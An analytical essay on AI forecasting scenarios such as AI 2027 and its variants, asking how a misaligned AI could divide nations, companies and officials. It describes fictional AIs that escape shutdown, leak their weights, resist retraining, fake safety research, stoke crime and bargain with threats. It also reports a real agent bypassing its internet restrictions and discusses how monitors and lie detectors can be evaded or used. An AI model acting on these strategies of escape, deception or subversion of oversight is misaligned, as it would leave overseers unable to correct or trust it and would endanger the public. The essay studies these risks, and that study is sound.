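*AI 2027* offers an unusual way to judge whether the humans would have cooperated on their own, because its second ending removes the plotting AI from the American side. After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. The first replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but researchers can read its thoughts and would notice any substantial plot. The next, Safer-2, is aligned. If the AI were the main cause of the division, the United States and China should get on better in this ending.

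In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China reach no agreement until July 2028, after their AIs have negotiated one. In December 2027, China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if the United States refuses. Diplomats have a list of ways to verify a deal, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, so they don't make one. Two months later, the next model, Safer-3, offers the president several strategies, including a compromise with China, and he chooses to race for victory. Both countries then open special zones and start building robots and weapons. The American government expects production to reach a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, about half a year sooner than in the race ending.

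The similarities between the race and slowdown endings support the view that the AI in the race ending is making use of a race that would have gone ahead anyway. The comparison is imperfect because China's AI is still misaligned in the slowdown ending and pushes its government towards the same build-up. The same people also wrote both endings, the slowdown ending second and from the same starting point, so the similarities may only reflect their beliefs about governments.

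The group's tabletop exercises don't settle the matter either. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run its game more than 30 times, and players have included congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end with somebody building superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. But the game begins in April 2027, when China has already stolen the American model and is close behind, so it can show how people behave in a race but not whether they would have entered one.

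The race ending is still arguably divide-and-rule, and the refused treaty is the best evidence. By November 2027, a coalition in favour of a pause is close to forming. China's leader wants one, and most Americans favour negotiating. A month earlier, European leaders held summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel and Russia joined them. The main opposition comes from the president and OpenBrain's leaders, so Agent-5 has only a few people to influence. It has just told OpenBrain's leaders that victory is within reach, a promise that makes sense only if the other side is an enemy.

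The president would probably have signed even without that promise. His government had ignored Chinese approaches in August, when no AI was promising victory. But China's terms were much better in November, so the promise may have been decisive.

The arms scare of 2028 looks more like the AIs' own work, because each AI deliberately frightens its own government. But Kokotajlo and colleagues think humans had probably lost any plausible chance of control by the end of 2027. If so, the AIs had hardly any coalition left to block by then, and they mainly gained factories from the scare.

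### Did competition prevent pauses in 2026?

The real rivalry between the United States and China already exists without an AI provoking it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* predicted a growing consensus in Washington that leading China in AI is a vital national interest. Xiao, a Chinese scholar writing before a visit by Trump, observed that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She still thought AI was one of the few areas where the two countries could usefully cooperate.

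But governments don't always act as if winning is all that matters. In the scenario, the White House tightens its limits on chip exports as the race intensifies. The real administration loosened them, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the exported chips could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided the clearest sign that competition discourages pausing. Its scaling policy sets out the safeguards it plans to have as its models become more capable, and it had pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a February revision dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

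OpenBrain's committee reasons similarly in October 2027, when it treats a two-month lead as too short to risk. The following month, with a three-month lead, OpenBrain's leaders think they are winning and see no reason to stop. This suggests that a company that will pause only when it is well ahead should decide beforehand how large a lead is enough, because it will be tempted to require a larger one once it gets there.

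In late September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

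Companies paused some of their work in 2026 without a treaty and without waiting for their rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

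A second pause at OpenAI went further. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, as well as any other tool use by those models. Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The safety team in *AI 2027* asks for a similar pause and fails to get it, so OpenAI's decision counts against the idea that a leading company would never stop using its best model while others are racing it.

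But the circumstances were easier than in the story. OpenAI was responding to things its agents had visibly done, whereas OpenBrain has only suspicious test results, and Agent-4 becomes more cautious after the vote to avoid producing anything worse. A careful enough AI might never give its developers an incident like the ones that led to the pauses of 2026. The August pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its big training run at the end of the month and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

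Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). But withholding a model from the public would have done little to stop Agent-4, which does its damage while OpenBrain uses it privately.

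Several company heads have said they want to develop AI more slowly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

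Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, but not to slowing down. It can let evaluators in whatever its competitors do, but it could lose its position if it slowed down alone. That fits a weaker version of the scenario's premise, in which companies will stop briefly to fix a fault they have seen but won't stop for months unless their rivals do too.

A longer pause would therefore probably need the two governments, which have been discussing other things. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. That plan would not limit how fast either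 country builds. It could still make a later agreement easier, because governments that already know how to test each other's claims about a model would have less to work out in a crisis like the one OpenBrain's committee faced.

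## How could an AI win some states over against others?

U3 and Agent-5 depend on governments not realising that an AI is working against them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Steven Veld published in January 2026, the American government tells the world that its most capable AI is probably misaligned. Agent-4 responds by asking other governments to take it in, and more than a dozen do.

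Veld makes two main changes to *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two close American competitors, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admits in his comment on Veld's story that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, which he considers a flaw. Veld also assumes that AIs are more persuasive, which helps Agent-4 recruit states, and that the American government reacts somewhat more competently, which helps it compete for them.

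### Escaping before the shutdown

In September 2027, Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. This is easy because they try often and Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security. If it copied its weights onto the internet instead, it would have little computing power, no excuse if anyone noticed, and no powerful allies. Agent-4 soon joins forces with DeepCent's AI. But after the American government orders the shutdown in late October, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, because it fears sabotage and its own model is now nearly as good. Before the freeze is finished, Agent-4 sends copies of itself to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud services around the world.

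Agent-4 is now weak, and a blocking coalition of governments might be able to hunt down its remaining copies. Agent-4 doesn't have to keep every government out of the coalition, because it needs only a few safe countries to keep working.

The United States and China could each switch Agent-4 off and still have another powerful AI. Most other countries have no powerful AI and fear that the United States will leave them behind. If they ran Agent-4 in their national data centres, it would gain computing power, a way into their infrastructure and military systems, and the attention of hundreds of powerful people. These would help it whether it later tried to take over or bargained for a share of the future.

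On 5 November, Agent-4 leaks its weights to Hugging Face, GitHub, file-sharing networks and dozens of underground forums. American authorities get them removed from the major platforms, but too late. The leak poses little risk to Agent-4, which is confident that nobody can retrain its goals and can refuse tasks that don't suit it or do them badly. A government that downloads the weights therefore gets a copy of Agent-4 that it can't control.

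### Agent-4's letter

Agent-4 then writes to political leaders in several dozen nations, asking them to trust it a little and to trust Washington less. It tells them that hosting it would let them keep up with the United States, that they could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that other countries will leave them behind if they refuse.

| Agent-4's claim | Is it true in the story? |
|---|---|
| The United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance | No. The government judged it more likely than not to be misaligned |
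| Leaders have good reason not to trust it completely | Yes |
| Washington wants to make other nations permanent client states or dissolve them | Partly. Officials want lasting global leadership, but they have also seriously considered a pause with China |
| The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI training and could build superintelligence within a year | Probably. It regains the lead in about a month |
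| Agent-4 can put its hosts on a level with the United States for the time being | Partly. They do well in cyberattacks but expect to fall behind eventually |
| Hosts can see everything it does and switch it off | No. It secretly hacks military software, and copies are running elsewhere |
| Countries that refuse will fall behind those that accept | Doubtful. Washington soon offers them another way to keep up |

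The claims about American power are the most accurate and the easiest to check. A foreign leader can count data centres but has no good way to examine Agent-4's motives. American experts got ambiguous results even with Agent-4's records and another advanced AI to help them, so a country with fewer specialists would probably do worse.

Agent-4's conclusion would not follow even if everything it wrote about Washington were true. A leader who had to live under either Agent-4 or the United States could sensibly choose the one he distrusted less. But a country that hosts Agent-4 still has to worry about the United States, and now has Agent-4 in its data centres as well. Hosting makes the country safer only if Agent-4 helps to restrain the United States without doing more harm in the process.

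The off switch is supposed to make that risk acceptable. A government can turn off the copies on its own servers, but not those held by a neighbouring country or by criminals. The government must also notice that something is wrong while it can still manage without Agent-4. If Agent-4 has been running the air defences for months, turning it off could leave the country exposed to neighbours who still use it.

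Agent-4 also benefits from rivalries among the countries it writes to. A leader who would prefer that nobody hosted it might still host it if he expected a rival to accept. India and Pakistan both end up hosting it. Veld doesn't give their separate reasons, but neither would want the other to have a superhuman military adviser first. In the letter, Agent-4 also offers personal and political help to leaders who might be tempted by it, and such a leader might accept an offer that was bad for his country.

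### The American counter-offer

The United States first threatens any government that hosts Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and wide trade restrictions, which it will urge its allies to adopt too.

It also sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power as a Sovereign Compute Fund, shared among the countries that accept it. These countries can use and adapt a version of Elara-3, the leading American model, that is far more capable than the public one. In return, they let American inspectors visit their large data centres from time to time to look for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a pattern that identifies the model even if it tries to disguise itself. The United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors.

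The closest allies also get seats on the committee that oversees American AI development. These allies are the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. They can vote on anything that might give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict, but not on most daily decisions.

The fund is generous. If American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power, as in *AI 2027*, the fund comes to about a tenth of the world's total, roughly what China has. All the close allies and several other countries accept.

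Yet Russia, Iran, Brazil, India, Pakistan and others refuse inspection and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They think the fund would leave them dependent on the United States, which would own the computers and could presumably cut them off. The United States has also not promised them access to later, more capable models. To these governments, Agent-4 seems to offer real control, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it without American permission.

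The offer also gives the least influence to the countries that most fear American power. Brazil and India would get computing time but no vote on whether the United States should seek a decisive advantage, while Germany and Japan would get both. A guarantee of future models and some say in the largest decisions might have won over a few of the countries that refused, though Russia and Iran would have been much harder to persuade.

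A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the story exaggerates how willing governments are to give up negotiating power. American presidents would indeed find it hard to let foreigners vote on military advantage. But the objection also applies to the countries that take in Agent-4, since they give up more control than the fund would have required. If governments guard their independence more closely than Veld assumes, fewer would accept either Washington's offer or Agent-4's.

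The inspections might also fail. Veld is very uncertain whether fingerprinting would work against an AI as capable as Agent-4. If it didn't, inspectors would have to check everything the data centres were running, and fewer countries would probably agree to that.

### Crime and propaganda

Low-stakes tasks don't give Agent-4 much power, so it creates problems that make governments need it more. Using the copies on the dark web, it makes hackers, terrorist groups and criminal syndicates far more effective. Some governments, not knowing that Agent-4 is behind the crimes, then let it into their cyberdefence and policing, and crime falls sharply.

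If a crime is traced to Agent-4, it claims that criminals tricked it into ignoring its rules. People do trick AI models this way, so the excuse is believable, but it should worry a government considering letting Agent-4 aim its missiles. Even a leader who didn't believe the excuse might want Agent-4's help, since criminals would have copies of it whether or not he used it. Elara-3 is the obvious alternative, but it is still worse at hacking than Agent-4 and would not stir up crime to win customers.

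Agent-4 and its Chinese ally also spread anti-American stories through chatbots and tens of thousands of disguised accounts, including one that Washington shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American ambitions. The Chinese AI had nudged experts towards this view in October, and the view appealed to Chinese leaders because they already believed that the United States wanted to dominate the world. Elara-3 and the American government respond more slowly, partly because they try to stay within the law and tell the truth.

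More and more countries demand that the United States stop developing AI, and some threaten to bomb its data centres. A pause would have threatened the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, but here it would help Agent-4 by holding back Elara-3, the AI most likely to overtake it. Countries that fear American superintelligence have good reason to demand a pause, so Agent-4 can encourage them without inventing a grievance.

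As tension grows, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drone swarms and cruise missiles. Where they don't, it breaks into whatever military software it can and leaves backdoors. It also helps a few terrorist groups start making dangerous viruses.

All this takes about four weeks, which is hard to believe. Governments usually need longer to test an ordinary computer system, let alone give it control of weapons. Veld answers that they are desperate. But Agent-4 couldn't spread the same steps over a year, because the United States has far more computing power and would soon make Elara-3 much stronger. Slow procurement and cautious generals might therefore defeat the plan even if many governments wanted Agent-4's help.

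### The drone strike and the settlement

On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm strikes a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to Elaris, the company behind Elara-3. Iran calls the attack self-defence and threatens to do worse unless the United States stops its AI progress. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

The story doesn't explain how the AIs bring about the strike. They decide it is time to turn the crisis into open conflict, and Iran attacks. Agent-4 may have persuaded Iran's leaders, in which case better diplomacy might have prevented the attack, or it may have been controlling the drones, in which case Iran needed to keep Agent-4 away from its weapons.

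American leaders have just regained the lead and are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises against it. Governments often bluff about war because they fear retaliation, but Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, which are behind much of this crisis, don't share that fear. They expect to become irrelevant if they wait, and they think control of galaxies is worth the risk of destruction. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops.

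The measured American response defeats the AIs' plan for war. The AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on getting humans to fight one another. After this response, they think they probably can't escalate the conflict far enough to cripple society's defences.

The restraint depended on knowing who was behind the crisis. In Clymer's story, the president thinks he is dealing only with China, so backing down looks like weakness. In Veld's, the world has known about Agent-4 since October, and Elara-3 can draw on that when explaining why the usual rules of deterrence don't apply. The public verdict on Agent-4 didn't keep it switched off, but did make it much harder for Agent-4 to start a war unnoticed.

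The Americans also had some luck. Neither AI had managed to break into any country's nuclear command systems, so they could not start a nuclear war without human help. Elara-3, the AI advising the White House, was also aligned. If it had been misaligned, it could have used the president's trust to recommend escalation. Veld acknowledges that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team.

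Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that the crisis might have led to a third world war. In the first case, Elara-3's advice would have led humans to lose most of the universe needlessly.

Agent-4 and the Chinese AI now approach Elara-3 directly. They say they have conventional and biological weapons and will use them if they must, but would rather make a deal. They don't care much about Earth. The three AIs agree that the Chinese AI will get half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 a quarter each. Elara-3 will manage its share for the United States and its allies. The White House sees no better option and accepts.

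The AIs get three-quarters of space, even though they would probably lose a war, because a war would kill a great many people and Elara-3 wants to avoid that. Elara-3 is also as cautious as the humans it represents. If those humans consider Earth plus a quarter of space 95% as good as having everything, they should prefer the deal to any war they have less than a 95% chance of winning, even before counting the dead.

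A reader who accepts that reasoning could still doubt the threat. A commenter on the blog pointed out that the AIs must prove to Elara-3 that their weapons are real while hiding them from everyone. They could perhaps show that they control one missile system without revealing the others. A secret stock of viruses would be harder to prove, and Elara-3 has good reason to suspect a bluff.

Agent-4's plan for war fails, but recruiting states still helps it. The states hosting it have given it access to weapons, which make its threat credible when it demands a quarter of space. It could hardly have made that demand with only a few copies running on cryptocurrency-mining farms.

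The hosts do badly. Agent-4 tells them about the public arms control treaty, which halts AI progress as they wanted, but not about the division of space. Decades later, Elara-3 helps to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Agent-4 had warned its hosts about an outcome close to this one, but it did not protect them when it bargained with the Americans.

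### Earlier versions of the idea

In *AI 2027*, a small group of American officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. The intelligence agencies worry most that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary for protection. Nobody knows how to prevent that, so the officials agree on an emergency system for shutting down data centres that show suspicious activity. This system would not have stopped Agent-4 in Veld's story, which was already in China by the time its American copies were shut down.

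The researcher Carl Shulman described such an alliance in more detail in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman reasoned that if the great powers distrusted one another too much to handle AI carefully, countries that were behind might offer a lot in exchange for the most advanced systems. An escaped AI could approach North Korea, or even China or Russia. The country would provide workers and infrastructure for robots or server farms that the AI controlled, and the AI would provide technology to help the country catch up.

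Shulman expected the AI and the government to have trouble trusting each other. The AI could start by handing over something whose value the government could check immediately, such as a useful technology. It could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused. Agent-4 makes that argument in its letter. Its free weights are also a version of the initial gift, since any government can see for itself how capable the model is.

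Shulman's AI can also use threats. It might release a disease it could already cure, and save those who surrendered, much as U3 does with Russia in Clymer's story. Shulman added that an AI with enough stolen information might threaten to assassinate individual leaders. In its dealings with states, Agent-4 relies more on offers and doesn't openly threaten the governments it wants to recruit.

### Would any government take the risk?

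Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He thought the AI might have to pretend to be a human group, such as a criminal gang that needed servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, such as that it had nothing against humans and would treat its helpers well afterwards. This might even be true, and treating them well would take few of its resources. The AI could combine these promises with threats, and it might negotiate better than any human politician. But Shulman didn't think persuasion was a "magic weapon", because people often resist it.

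Patel's objection is stronger against the bargain Shulman described than against Agent-4's offer. Shulman's bargain would give the AI control of robots and servers from the beginning, so the danger is obvious. Under Agent-4's offer, a government would run a program on its own computers, and the first users would give the program only minor work. A leader might sensibly refuse a robot army but accept help with tax records, and then find it harder to refuse help with cyberattacks a few weeks later.

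The AI could also win over some states even if most governments sensibly refuse its offer. Suppose it writes to 40 leaders, and each has a 10% chance of accepting, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, and on average four accept. Real leaders would watch one another, so a disaster in one country could scare off the rest, or a success could bring in many more.

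The number of hosts an AI needs depends on what it can do for them. Shulman argued that an AI would need fewer allies if it made each one much stronger, for example by aiming weapons better or finding hidden nuclear submarines. He compared this to the early fighting in the Iraq wars, when, as he recalled, American forces with much better-aimed weapons inflicted about a hundred casualties for each one they suffered. But one poor, isolated country might not have enough computers or factories for this. The AIs in Veld's scenario have more than a dozen hosts and a powerful position in China, but they still don't think they would win.

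Governments have helped dangerous outsiders before to hurt an enemy. In 1917, Germany helped Lenin travel home to Russia because it hoped he would weaken the Russian war effort, though it did not want communism to spread. The comparison only partly supports Shulman's side of the argument, because Agent-4's hosts would be inviting it into their own country, while Germany sent Lenin to another.

Veld's story partly supports Patel. China had strong reasons to keep Agent-4 running, and its own AI had told it that the American tests were unreliable, yet it still froze its copies. A government with a good alternative may well decide that running such an AI isn't worth the risk. Countries without an alternative are more likely to run one, and the American fund reduces the number of such countries. The fund would probably have done more if Washington had offered it before Agent-4's letter arrived,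 when accepting American help did not yet mean giving up a rival offer.

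## How does the AI divide companies, officials and experts within a country?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 needs foreign hosts because its own government shuts it down. An AI could avoid being shut down by stopping those in its own country who suspect it from convincing those who could switch it off. Those who suspect it are mostly rival companies, safety researchers and other AIs, and officials can usually find a reason to doubt each of them.

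### A true accusation from a rival

In Clymer's story, a company called Arthropodic is about four months behind OpenEye and has an AI named Claudius. Several of U3's competitors warn that OpenEye's lie detectors, tools meant to show when a model is being deceptive, don't work. Claudius also accuses U3 of being misaligned. Both claims are true, but officials dismiss them because companies that lag behind OpenEye have an incentive to call it reckless and slow it down.

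Honest and rational officials could reach the same conclusion. A warning is informative only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Arthropodic would gain from slowing OpenEye whether or not the danger is real, so officials would expect it to complain either way.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that U3 is misaligned. She expects a rival to accuse it 95% of the time if it is misaligned and 80% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her estimate after hearing the accusation should be

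(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12.

The accusation has raised her estimate only from 10% to 12%. Now suppose the warning comes from an OpenEye researcher who resigns and gives up most of her savings to deliver it. Few people would do that even if the danger were real, but far fewer would do it if it weren't.

| Source of the warning | Chance of a warning if U3 is misaligned | Chance of a warning if it isn't | The official's new estimate |
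|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that gains from slowing OpenEye | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| A researcher who gives up most of her savings | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The sacrifice helps because it deters people who would warn only for their own advantage, but it doesn't deter those who are sincerely mistaken. At a company with thousands of employees, somebody may well resign over a danger that doesn't exist, so the official should use a higher figure than 5%.

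U3 then tries to silence its accusers by breaking into data centres and replacing Claudius and other rivals with imitations that share its goals, though some centres are too well defended to attack. Clymer doesn't say what the imitations tell anyone. If the false Claudius withdrew its accusation, officials would probably find that very reassuring, because a company that is behind gains nothing by clearing the leader's name.

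The officials in the story weigh the evidence, but they also think that debatable scientific concerns shouldn't slow the country down when America has to win. That is a judgement about what America would lose by stopping, and it could have led them to ignore a much better warning.

Officials could also have learned more without trusting Claudius, because researchers can test whether a lie detector works. But U3 controls the results of OpenEye's experiments, and it makes promising methods of reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and bad ones look like breakthroughs. Some of OpenEye's safety staff already suspect that U3's goals have drifted. With accurate results, they might have backed Claudius, and officials would have found it harder to put its claims down to commercial rivalry. People habitually discount a rival's claims, and U3 merely benefits when officials do so, but its faked results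 do divide OpenEye's researchers from outsiders who are right.

### Two AIs test each other

American officials take the warning more seriously in the AI Futures Project's scenario. On 10 October 2027, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. Some people dismiss it as science fiction, but the president orders Agent-4 and its rival Elara-3 to test each other's alignment.

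The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of both models the complete memories and logs of each. Over a week, the AIs run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to design. They decode each other's memories, give each other tasks and watch for sabotage, and search each other's internal activity for signs of deception.

Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, including evidence that it helped China steal it, and it responds to the accusation by casting suspicion on Elara-3. The human scientists can't tell from the results which AI to believe.

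Testing both models was reasonable, since Elara-3 might have been misaligned too. But it let Agent-4 testify against Elara-3, the model that had accused it, in a dispute too technical for those judging it to follow on their own. Agent-4 could weaken the accusation by raising enough doubt about Elara-3, even without looking innocent itself.

The report also makes the accusation harder to accept, because it concludes that a misaligned model of this kind could probably resist retraining. The United States would therefore have to shut down its most capable AI and build another by different methods. The White House does so anyway, because it doesn't demand certainty and treats the ambiguous evidence as enough.

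Agent-4's tampering works better on readers in China. The public sees only a redacted report, and Chinese researchers rely on their own AI, Deep-1, to interpret it. Deep-1 is secretly allied with Agent-4 and encourages the researchers' doubts. Most experts remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, more deeply aligned than Elara-3, and that Washington called Agent-4 misaligned because it wouldn't support American dominance.

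By the reasoning in the Bayesian example, the shutdown should have impressed them, because the United States gave up its best model and fell behind China, which is a lot to give up for a false accusation. But if Agent-4 had refused to serve American ambitions, Washington would have lost much less by switching it off, so the shutdown would persuade only people who thought Washington still valued the model.

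Veld still thinks an aligned AI has an advantage in such a contest, because "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do." His scenario partly supports this, since Elara-3 looks more and more trustworthy as testing continues into November. By then, though, Agent-4 has copies outside the United States and China, so the truth has come out too late to contain it.

### Agent-5 as a lobbyist

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, no rival AI can challenge Agent-5 in front of the Oversight Committee. Agent-5 has access to OpenBrain's emails and internal messages, and it knows which evidence would make the committee stop and which would make it trust Agent-5 more. It keeps the first kind from appearing and quickly supplies the second in polished form. The committee had already voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and nothing bad has happened since.

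By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all do so for hours a day. It slants its advice to suit its own plans. It also trades favours, for instance by telling an official that a senator is interested in some project and might support the official's agenda if they worked together.

Human lobbyists make such deals too, but they don't usually advise everyone involved. Some copies of Agent-5 run on separate, secure computers and are supposed to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has built in ways for them to pass on anything useful. If two officials in different departments each had doubts about Agent-5, it could know about both before either knew of the other's doubts. It could then offer one of them something she wanted. Agent-5 uses blackmail only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

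Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose influence without any action on its part, because rivals who do use it outperform them. After a while, the people with the most power are mostly those who trust it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that none of this requires extraordinary persuasion. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe the case for trusting it. This is a convincing explanation of the committee's decision, since the members needed a reason to continue, not a change of mind. But Agent-5 has also read all of the company's messages, designed much of the system that monitors it, and become the daily adviser to most of the government, which no typical lobbyist has done. The plot depends more on this access than on the kind of persuasive skill that experimenters can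 measure.

People also pay less attention to Agent-5's critics because the critics' earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes never came true. By mid-2028, people joke about AI safety researchers. When the researchers point out that superintelligent AIs wrote the arguments for trusting superintelligent AIs, others reply that nobody expected a proof and that nothing bad has happened. Some critics admit they were wrong, and many of the rest soften after long talks with Agent-5, which is wise and very likeable.

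It is sensible for officials to distrust a forecaster who has often been wrong, but a mistake to be reassured by a quiet 2028. An aligned AI would behave well that year, and so would a misaligned AI that was waiting until humans could no longer stop it. If the two are equally likely to produce a quiet year, then a quiet year should not change an official's estimate of the chance that the AI is misaligned.

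### Calm at home and rivalry abroad

In one respect, *AI 2027* doesn't fit the usual picture of divide-and-rule. By the end of 2027, when Agent-5 is advising much of the government, American politics has become friendlier and less partisan, and the economy is booming. In 2028, the government manages job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced by AI, and politicians are unusually generous to those who lose out.

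The scenario doesn't say that Agent-5 set out to reduce partisanship. Prosperity and good advice might explain the decline, and an aligned AI could have had the same effect. But a misaligned AI would have good reason to want less partisanship, given what happened two months earlier.

In October, the leaked memo starts a furious argument, and Congress subpoenas officials, OpenBrain executives and safety researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. The White House responds by setting up the Oversight Committee, and in the slowdown ending public pressure helps persuade the committee to vote for slowing down. The opposition can gain by attacking a technology that the government supports, so it looks for faults and publicises them. If the parties get along, fewer people have a reason to investigate.

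Rivalry with China helps Agent-5, because the arms scare of 2028 brings it weapons and factories. So a quarrel helps an AI if each side gives its AI more power to beat the other, and harms it if one side can win support by calling for the AI to be switched off.

The two kinds of conflict can also interfere with each other. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been trying for years to turn Americans against AI, and they add to the October backlash. Foreign rivalry therefore produces some of the domestic anger that Agent-5 would rather avoid. But supporters of OpenBrain could use the bots' involvement to dismiss genuine critics.

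An AI that nobody trusts yet may prefer disorder in its own country. Agent-4, for example, wins work from frightened governments by secretly helping criminals. But Agent-5 already has the government's trust and could lose it in a crisis. When layoffs bring 10,000 protesters to Washington in April 2026, U3 neither calms nor encourages them. This is probably because it expects to win by force within months and won't need public trust for long.

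### What would make a true warning credible?

When a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog called its scenario hype for investors, another reader replied that Daniel Kokotajlo had quit OpenAI and risked 80% of his family's net worth to expose a nondisparagement agreement, a contract that stops former employees from criticising the company. The second reader argued that Kokotajlo would have stayed if he had wanted only money. This is a good answer to the charge of greed, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are right. He risked the money to be free to criticise OpenAI, not to back any particular prediction.

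Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and his warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, seem to have had some effect on the US Senate in September 2026. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people familiar with talks among Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune told Semafor that his resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill. Coxon came from one of the leading companies, so senators couldn't dismiss his warning as a competitor's jealousy, as the officials in Clymer's scenario do with Claudius. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from unnamed sources describing a bill under negotiation.

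A warning may also be easier to believe from a group that isn't developing a competing model. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal is meant to slow the whole field, so it would not help one company overtake another. The group could still be biased, because it has published predictions that it might like to see confirmed.

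Visible harm is more persuasive than a memo. In Veld's scenario, an AI called Neuro-2 removes a safety check from hospital software, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. Veld thinks the deaths and rising unemployment prepare the public and the government to act on the Agent-4 memo a few months later. One commenter disagreed, saying that the deaths would be in the news for a day and that it would take about 10,000 to have that effect. That figure looks too high, because OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though nobody is known to have died.

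The most promising remedy is in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where researchers get the evidence from Agent-4 itself. OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so the copies can communicate only through English messages. It then brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely.

The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. Every copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the copies can't agree on a story, and they start to contradict one another as the experts keep asking about details. The researchers also have a new lie detector, trained on lies they have found in Agent-4's messages. They learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's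 thoughts and was hiding its discoveries so that it could give its successor its own goals. OpenBrain's leaders then shut it down.

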